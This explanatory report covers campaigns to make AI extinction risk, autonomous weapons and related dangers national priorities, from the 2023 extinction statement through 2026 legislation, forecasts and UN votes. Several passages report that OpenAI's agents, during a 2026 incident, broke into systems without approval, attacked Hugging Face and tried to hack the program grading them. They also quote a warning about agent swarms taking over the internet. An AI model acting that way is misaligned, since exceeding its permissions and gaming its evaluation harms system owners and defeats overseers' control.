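# Public advocacy for making AI weapons, engineered pathogens and extinction risk national priorities: arguments, coalitions and effects

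## What it means to make an AI risk a national priority, and who is asking for it

Since 2023, a growing number of organisations, scientists and legislators have asked governments to give the gravest dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) the same priority as nuclear war and pandemics. They warn of three dangers: weapons, including those that select and attack a target without a further human decision; engineered pathogens, which are disease agents deliberately altered or built in a laboratory; and human extinction caused by an AI that people can no longer control. Much of the campaigning is in the United States, with related efforts in Britain and Canada.

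Making an AI risk a national priority means giving it attention, money and legislation ahead of competing problems. Legislative time is limited, so time spent on AI is unavailable for issues such as health insurance. The British non-profit ControlAI writes in its *Campaign Statement* for Canada that protection from superintelligent AI "must be a national security priority". Its *Campaign Statement* for the United Kingdom asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In November 2026 the Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called reining in the leading AI companies "our top priority in Congress", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wrote in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* that AI gets far too little discussion in Congress, in the media and among the public.

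Sanders later put this demand into a bill with Casar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and review procedures in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". Other proposals in Congress are much milder. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting, and a "kill switch" that would let a company stop its own system.

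### The vocabulary

A *frame* is a way of presenting an issue that selects some of its features and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. One speaker arguing for a British ban described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This security frame suggests a response through defence ministries and treaties. Irreplaceable, a new American campaign group, blames "a handful of rich and powerful tech executives", which suggests public control of companies. *Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A poll that asks only how worried people are about AI doesn't measure its salience, because someone who says AI frightens her may still vote based on petrol prices.

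*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event with mass casualties or very large damage, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals. Several laws set a numerical threshold for it. *Extinction risk* is the risk that humanity dies out. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be a catastrophe but would not come close to causing extinction. Legislators can support rules against catastrophic risk even if they don't believe any claims about extinction. Campaigners often call extinction risk "existential risk", although that term also covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of what happens to them.

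*Superintelligence* means a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, such as a system better than the best physicist, the best lawyer and the best salesman. Sanders and Casar's bill defines it more broadly. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, any that someone could easily modify to do so, and any that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would therefore ban an AI that only equalled people at many tasks, so it could apply to systems much closer to existing products than its title suggests. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026.

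In American politics, *preemption* occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. If Congress passed a national AI law with a preemption clause, a stricter California rule could stop applying. A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, for example, is a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates. Its founders are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

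### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"National priority" has no fixed legal meaning, so it is hard to tell when a campaign has succeeded. Advocates and reporters often conflate four outcomes that require different evidence: people are worried, people rank the issue high, legislators speak about it, and a binding rule passes.

Worry is the easiest form of public concern about AI to find. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that about two in three Americans told Politico's pollsters there is at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a September 2026 poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation, 64% said AI was developing "too fast". But respondents could give these answers without ranking AI above any other concern.

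The public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported the finding in April 2026. The foundation presumably hoped for a different result, which makes the finding somewhat more credible. But the ranking compares worries about AI only with one another, not with issues such as inflation or crime, and it predates the alarming incidents of that summer. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This comes closer to measuring salience, but it combines AI with data centres, so a voter angry about an electricity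 bill counts the same as one afraid of extinction.

Most of what ControlAI claims to have achieved is legislators speaking out, which includes giving speeches, signing statements, holding hearings and introducing bills. Andrea, in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, counts more than 200 parliamentarians briefed, a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers, two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The coalition had more than 125 members by July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). These are the organisation's own tallies of its influence, and even if they are accurate, none of the items obliges a company to do anything.

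Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026, but only the president can formally do that under the National Emergencies Act, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. No vote followed, and his bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders had also held the floor for more than eight and a half hours in December 2010 to oppose a tax deal, which passed anyway.

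A binding rule is one that somebody must obey. The AI accord that the heads of several leading companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, so it is not binding. It also matters whom a rule binds. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), describes a December 2025 executive order in which Trump told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. The order has force, but it is aimed against regulation. Some votes matter a great deal without producing any rule about AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote that Gage credits to an alliance of left and right. The vote left states free to legislate but required nothing of developers.

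The four outcomes also need not arrive in order. A legislature can pass a technical reporting rule that few voters have heard of, and widespread worry can last for years without a vote, so inferring one outcome from another requires an argument. In his December speech, Sanders cited local ballot measures against data centres as "an unmistakable message" to Congress. Those measures are binding, but only on construction, and the votes for them don't establish whether the same people want a ban on superintelligence.

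### Who is asking, and who is resisting

Kate Gage, executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, sorts the field into six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Texas Public Radio divides it differently. It separates "safetyists", who research the dangers and publicly call for regulation, from effective altruists, a philanthropic movement that funds much of this work. It also includes people who regard AI as a normal technology and reject both utopian and dystopian stories about it.

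The AI Populists are the only faction on Gage's map that starts from the question of who has power, rather than what AI is. An AI Populist can therefore favour a halt to data-centre building without having any opinion on extinction. On the right, The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a similar camp of sceptics, often religious or populist, who fear for workers, families and local communities, and it names Senator Josh Hawley among them. Mint's *MAGA is divided over the promise and perils of AI* calls their opponents within the Republican Party techno-libertarians.

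The table below groups the main actors and gives the nearest faction on Gage's map.

| Group | Examples | What they ask for | Nearest faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety organisations | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Public First | Priority for catastrophic and extinction risks; binding rules for frontier developers; from some, a ban on superintelligence | AI Safety |
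| Ethics groups and critics | Center for AI & Digital Policy; the computer scientist Timnit Gebru | Action on present harms such as bias, surveillance and exploitation of workers | AI Ethics |
| Left populists | Bernie Sanders, Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | Curbs on the power of AI companies and their money; from Sanders, also a pause and a ban | AI Populists |
| Right populists | Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley, Humans First | Protection of workers, children and communities; from Bannon, slower development and no US technology for China | MAGA Populists |
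| Industry-backed opponents | Leading the Future | Light regulation; one federal law that preempts the states | Tech Right |
| Pragmatists | Policy specialists who work on legislation | Workable bill text | Pragmatists |

These groups often use the same words to mean different things. Gage notes in her September 2026 edition that "safety" means extinction risk to the safety organisations, bias and discrimination to the ethicists, and child protection to MAGA populists. The Tech Right sees it as a cover for regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. A politician who promises "AI safety" without specifying which risks it covers has therefore committed to very little.

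The table does not show a simple contest between the public and the industry, since Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, according to Gage. Opponents accuse the safety camp of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee on the safety side, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in his own movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies". Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, objects that the money flowing to the opposing camps has polarised the field while civil rights need more attention. The danger itself is also disputed. The Inquirer reported in April 2026 that most AI experts in academia and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole.

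It can also be unclear whom a group speaks for. Humans First says it represents conservatives and Trump's base, but people familiar with the administration told Axios (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026) that nobody in the group has any influence in the White House. Gage judges that the safety, ethics and AI populist camps all lack power there.

The Pragmatists are the hardest group for outsiders to see because they shape the text of bills and don't run campaigns. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who spoke to AP about audits for all frontier developers, seems to do this kind of work. If a binding rule passes, people in her position may have written much of it.

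### Dates, 2023 to 2026

- **March 2023:** More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts call for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, in an open letter that Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recalls.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), announces a one-sentence statement that sets extinction risk from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.
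- **December 2024:** ControlAI's published record of its work with lawmakers begins.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws.
- **October 2025:** The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio join a call to prohibit superintelligence, which *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) later quotes.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
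- **25 March 2026:** Sanders introduces the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).
- **By April 2026:** Figures from left and right, Sanders and Bannon among them, endorse a joint declaration on AI policy.
- **Late July to September 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their AI agents carried out unapproved activities online, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face.
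- **3 September 2026:** Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce their bill in Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.
- **8 September 2026:** The researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigns from Anthropic in protest; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others then call for a slowdown.
- **Later in September 2026:** Company heads sign the voluntary accord with Trump.
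- **20 October 2026:** The day that Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* sets for a protest with 18 partner organisations.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
- **2 December 2026:** Sanders declares AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. In the same week Irreplaceable launches a seven-figure campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

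## The extinction argument: one sentence beside pandemics and nuclear war

Campaigners who ask governments to rank AI with the gravest dangers still rely on a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023. In the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, researchers, executives and public figures declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They place it "alongside" other dangers to whole societies, and give pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

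The wording allows people with very different views to sign. "Mitigating" a risk means reducing it, so signatories need not believe it can be eliminated. "Alongside" puts AI on a par with the other risks, so someone who fears nuclear war more can still sign. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how an AI might kill everyone. It is still a strong claim, because governments maintain treaties, stockpiles and agencies for pandemics and nuclear war, and in 2023 they had nothing comparable for AI.

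The organisers said they kept the statement short because experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks while public discussion ranged over many others, and brevity might open up the subject. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Common knowledge means that everyone in a group knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A computer scientist in 2022 might have worried about extinction but kept quiet, assuming that her colleagues would think her a crank. If half of them had the same worry and made the same assumption, nobody would have spoken. A public list of names can end that silence by showing worried experts that others share their concern, even if it offers no new argument about AI.

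The organisers did not say why the statement contains no policy, but one reason may be that it would have been hard to find one that everyone who signed could support. The signatories include the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the head of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

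More than 350 people had signed by the time Roll Call published *Experts say AI poses 'extinction' level of risk*. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. It counted three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, among the signatories: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman. Its press release noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. Elon Musk had not signed either, although he had signed a much more demanding letter two months earlier.

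That letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. The letter also proposed longer-term policies, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, and liability for harm caused by AI. As precedents for halting a technology, it cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

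More than 1,100 people had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered its launch, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The count has since passed 31,000, but no leading laboratory paused. Because the letter made a demand with a deadline, its failure was easy to see. It also gave critics plenty to reject. A reader could share the fear of losing control and still think that six months was arbitrary, or that the letter's questions about jobs and propaganda belonged elsewhere. The extinction sentence avoids these problems, but a government can agree with it without acting.

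The sentence proposed no policy, but others have since attached one to it. ControlAI quotes it on a campaign page, shows Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among its signatories, and tells visitors that prohibiting superintelligence can prevent the risk. Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He did sign the sentence, but his signature is not evidence that he supports the ban.

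### From a worry to a priority

The statement gives a conclusion without premises. To reach it, an advocate needs something like the following argument:

1. The probability that AI causes human extinction is not negligible.
2. Extinction would be a greater loss than any other disaster for which governments prepare.
3. Governments can reduce the probability at a tolerable cost.
4. They now do far less about it than its size warrants.
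5. Therefore they should give it a priority like that of pandemics and nuclear war.

A month later, staff of the Center for AI Safety set out the case for the probability premise. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into malicious use, races between developers, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue" AIs that escape human control. But the argument depends on how likely these dangers are, and explaining how they could happen doesn't establish that.

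Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, relied on analogies to argue that the risk was tractable and neglected. He said in the centre's press release that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. The pandemic analogy supports the neglect premise fairly well, since it shows that a society can underprepare for a danger that specialists have described. The nuclear analogy supports tractability less well, because states owned the warheads and could count each other's missiles, whereas private companies build AI and their training runs are much harder to see from outside.

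The size of the loss depends on whose lives are counted. Longtermists, who hold that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, include all the people who would never be born. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) object that this reasoning would also require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for small reductions in risk, so a democratic government cannot use it to guide policy. They argue that governments don't need it, since standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

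Under their suggestion, the expected number of deaths is simply the probability of extinction multiplied by the roughly 340 million people now living in the United States. The table spreads these deaths over 75 years, roughly the rest of the century, and gives the value of a policy that cut the risk by a tenth. It values each death averted at $10 million, a round figure somewhat below what American agencies use, and ignores discounting.

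| Probability of extinction | Expected American deaths | Per year over 75 years | Expected deaths averted by cutting the risk by a tenth | Value of that cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 million | about 453,000 | 3.4 million | $34 trillion |
| 1% | 3.4 million | about 45,000 | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.01% | 34,000 | about 450 | 3,400 | $34 billion |

At a 10% probability, AI ranks with heart disease and cancer among the largest threats to American lives. At 1% it is close to road accidents, which kill about 40,000 Americans a year. At 0.01% it falls below bicycle accidents. The loss and the assumed effect of the policy are the same in every row, so the probability alone moves AI from the top of the list to near the bottom.

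Even at 0.01%, however, a policy that cut the risk by a tenth would be worth $34 billion, as the last column shows. That would pay for a lot of safety research and testing, but it would not justify closing an industry worth far more. So a low probability can justify modest measures but not drastic ones. The one-tenth reduction is an illustrative assumption, though, and a policy that had no effect on the risk would be worth nothing in any row.

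### Where the probabilities come from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the probability estimates on which the extinction argument depends. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic using past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but that none of these works for extinction by AI.

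Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids using theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and physics gives the size at which an impact would become a global catastrophe. Nobody has an equivalent model of technological progress and government.

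Estimates of the risk therefore rest on judgement, and they vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a forecasting specialist with a strong record, put it at 0.38%. Applied to the American population, those medians mean about 10 million and 1.3 million expected deaths. An AI expert at the 75th percentile said 12%, while a superforecaster at the 25th percentile gave a figure too close to zero to distinguish on a chart of the results. Few participants changed their minds, despite cash incentives for persuading others.

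Narayanan and Kapoor show that trusting whoever has the better record can't settle the matter, because a habit of exaggerating tiny risks is, in practice, undetectable. A forecaster who knew the true probability of every event but never gave a figure below 1% would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Telling her apart from a forecaster who always gave the true probability, with 95% confidence, would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the habit exists, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

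They also object on political grounds. A state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and a sceptical citizen does not have to accept a forecaster's unexplained guess as one. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They strongly disagree with the 2023 statement but praise its bluntness, because it did not present a fear as a percentage. But without some probability, even a vague one, nothing in the statement explains why AI belongs beside nuclear war and an alien invasion does not.

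Advocates of precaution can reply that a risk is not small just because its size is unknown. Suppose an official thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is 0.01%, and a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and it is 10%. Her overall probability is then just over 1%, and the expected loss is about 3.4 million American lives. The pessimists' figure accounts for most of that total, and would do so unless she were almost certain they were wrong. If no one can defend a number, no one can defend calling the risk negligible either, or predicting, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that restricting AI would probably increase it.

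A weakness of this reply is that the official's 10% confidence in the pessimists is also an unsupported number, and she could get almost any answer by changing it. Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on the future of AI, but he warns that a mean misleads when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The official's average of 1%, for example, is an estimate that neither camp holds. Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a principle about government that better forecasts would not settle.

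Advocates can also reply that governments spend heavily on preventing nuclear war without a usable base rate. Only one war has included nuclear attacks, and no two nuclear powers have ever exchanged them. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a frequency before acting. It doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because nuclear warheads exist and tests have measured what they do, whereas the route from a misbehaving AI system to the death of everyone is in dispute.

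Events in summer 2026 provided evidence for part of that route. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to touch and tried to hack the program that graded them. The 2022 forecasts and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay predate the attack. It makes loss of control less speculative, and a forecaster should probably raise her estimate. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which would also require vastly greater capabilities and the failure of every attempt to stop the system.

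Asking for "the" probability also ignores how far the risk from AI may depend on policy. An asteroid's path does not depend on legislation, so astronomers can state the risk first and discuss responses afterwards. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on how people build and govern the technology. If he is right, a single figure omits what a legislator most needs to know, which is how far her bill would reduce the risk, and none of the forecasts above includes that estimate.

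### When the warning comes from the people building it

Since 2023, many of the most prominent warnings have come from people who make AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei published a 38-page essay in January 2026 about a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage from superhuman intelligence. Six months later, employees of several companies made a joint request.

Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. The signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that the non-profits Guidelight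 AI Standards and Encode AI supported the initiative. The letter had 1,134 names at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 in the version that the software developer Simon Willison cites.

Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) admired this in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In his reading, the drafters asked for preparations but left open whether to slow down now, preferred "pacing" to words such as "pause", and did not spell out the full threat to human existence. This let people who disagreed on all three points sign. The personal comments beside the letter show how much they differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while Laura Weidinger of Google compares AI with electricity and asks that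 it be introduced deliberately.

ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the carefully worded letter as a demand to slow development, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly noted that the letter called for neither a stop nor a pause.

The employees' letter proposed a modest policy without mentioning extinction, whereas the 2023 statement named extinction but proposed no policy. Their purposes overlapped, however. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed both and now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination. The employees also conceded a weakness in the case for priority when they wrote that the world still lacks the tools to control the pace of AI. If they are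 right, governments would have to develop those tools before they could treat the problem as tractable.

The letter explains why people who fear a technology go on building it. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and may do nothing for overall safety, so each continues even if all would prefer to slow together. This problem is known as a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used in the title of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The explanation is coherent, but it is also convenient for the companies, since it allows each of them to keep building the technology while warning about it.

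Amodei went further in September, amid resignations and warnings from AI researchers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for a change of mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposed that

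- frontier companies give outside evaluators the access of an employee, which Anthropic committed to do at once;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress;
- democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because nobody could have used the time. He writes that studying the dangers of those early models was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and attack, so researchers can learn from them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman backed the proposal and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk, who had also endorsed it, added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the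 public, a much smaller concession than Amodei wanted.

### Hype, capture, or belief

Critics offer two explanations for such warnings, both based on the companies' self-interest. One is hype, since a product that might end civilisation sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. The other is regulatory capture, since the leading firms can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market flotation, though he himself took it at face value. Quartz had already described the January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

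An opinion piece published in Dossier after the November midterms asks why executives keep building AI if the dangers are so grave. But it also complains that Amodei's talk of doom has made voters distrust AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such talk helps sell it. Both could be true, since the warnings could appeal to investors while putting off voters, but critics who call the warnings hype should say which audience they are meant to win over.

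A financial interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, so the charge needs evidence about conduct. The strongest evidence would be internal messages in which executives dismissed the danger they describe in public. Lobbying for rules that burden a company's competitors and against rules that burden the company itself would also support the charge. Evidence that a company accepted real costs before any law required them would count against the charge.

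Critics can point to Altman's behaviour in May 2023. He told a Senate committee that government intervention would be "critical", and about a week later he said he had "many concerns" about the European Union's draft AI Act and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, as Roll Call reported. This is consistent with a company wanting regulation on its own terms, but also with an executive sincerely wanting regulation and thinking a particular draft is bad, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

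A more serious suspicion is that Amodei's plan would benefit the companies already ahead. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would preserve the leaders' position. He admits that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support. He has also backed restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and these would hold back foreign competitors. On the other hand, his evaluators would go into frontier companies, starting with his own, so that measure doesn't seem designed to keep out small newcomers. Critics of regulatory capture also look for attempts to outlaw open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison quotes a statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" on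 them. The denial comes from an interested party, but it can be checked against Anthropic's lobbying record.

AI companies that warn of danger already risk government restrictions on their models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns about similar capabilities forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A firm that exaggerated its models' powers purely for publicity would invite more such restrictions. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, which would be strong evidence of sincerity if outsiders could verify the amounts. The record is consistent with a company that believes its own warnings and also wants rules it can accept. It can be explained without hype or regulatory capture, though it doesn't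 rule out either.

The usual reply is that independent scientists say the same. Hinton had resigned from Google to speak about the risks before he signed the 2023 statement. Bengio and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, signed as university professors. It is hard to see what any of the three would gain from a licensing rule that favoured OpenAI. Their agreement undermines the claim that the industry invented the danger, but it does not show that they endorse whatever policy a company attaches to it.

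Signatories can also lose their independence over time. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan signed in 2023 as academics at Berkeley; by July 2026, when they signed the employees' letter, Song was a vice-president at Meta and Dragan at Google. Their views may not have changed, but they no longer count as outside witnesses. A list of signatures also shows only that hundreds of respected people are worried, not what share of their colleagues agree.

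## The weapons argument: autonomous weapons, and AI as a matter of national security

Armies already use AI to find and strike targets, and the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether a person must make the final decision to kill. The case against these weapons does not depend on predicting human extinction. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, ten years before the one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

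No human approves an autonomous weapon's individual strikes, so its operator may not know what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A remotely piloted drone doesn't count if a human decides on each strike, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The most upsetting examples are therefore easy to misuse as evidence about autonomous weapons. Ukrainian civilians describe drones hunting them as they shop, but humans control those drones remotely, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Activists say that armies have used autonomous drones in a few cases, but outsiders often can't check this because a drone's wreckage doesn't show whether a human chose the target.

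The main legal objection is that machines can't judge who may lawfully be attacked. The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that machines don't understand the contextual signals that distinguish these soldiers from those still fighting. Another worry is that the technology will become cheap enough for terrorists and repressive police forces. Someone could, in theory, program a swarm of drones to kill everyone carrying a poster.

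### From a small coalition to a UN majority

Human Rights Watch and other non-profits launched the campaign for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The campaign now calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and for restrictions on other autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch also appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war under which "the dictates of the public conscience" can count where no treaty applies. On this argument, if most people find a weapon abhorrent, that is a reason to treat it as unlawful. Opinion polls therefore matter more in this debate than in most arguments about weapons.

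In July 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and the physicist Stephen Hawking signed an open letter against a "military AI arms race" (Sauer, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, 2016). Within days, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied with *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015), which argued that machines don't suffer from fatigue or combat stress, so responsibly built weapons might make war somewhat less confused. This humanitarian argument for autonomy is empirical, and would succeed if such weapons killed fewer civilians than tired soldiers do.

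The short film *Slaughterbots*, released in November 2017 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, moved the argument away from the battlefield. In the film, palm-sized drones with face recognition and small explosive charges murder politicians and students, and nobody can tell who sent them. Russell argued that such drones would be weapons of mass destruction because they are scalable: one person might launch a thousand of them, whereas a thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them. Paul Scharre of CNAS answered that governments would develop defences and that terrorists would struggle to obtain such drones in large numbers.

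Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Campaigners have therefore also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly votes on the issue first in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, and later in full session.

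| Year | First Committee (for–against) | Full Assembly (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5 | 152–4 |
| 2024 | 161–3 | 166–3 |
| 2025 | 156–5 | 164–6 |
| 2026 | 163–5 | – |

Support for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons has been very high since the first vote and has stayed about level. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* presents the 2024 result as an increase, and the full Assembly's votes do suggest a jump from 2023, but the committee's votes show no such growth. Attendance explains part of the difference. In 2024 the total rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the full session because five more states, among them Botswana and Grenada, voted yes.

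The opposition has changed more. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and the 15 abstentions included China, India, Israel and Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The United States was in neither group. By October 2026 it was voting no, along with Israel and the original three, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). These resolutions are not binding. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes the 2025 text as a call for the parties to the convention to finish drafting elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations.

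### What Geneva agreed in November 2026

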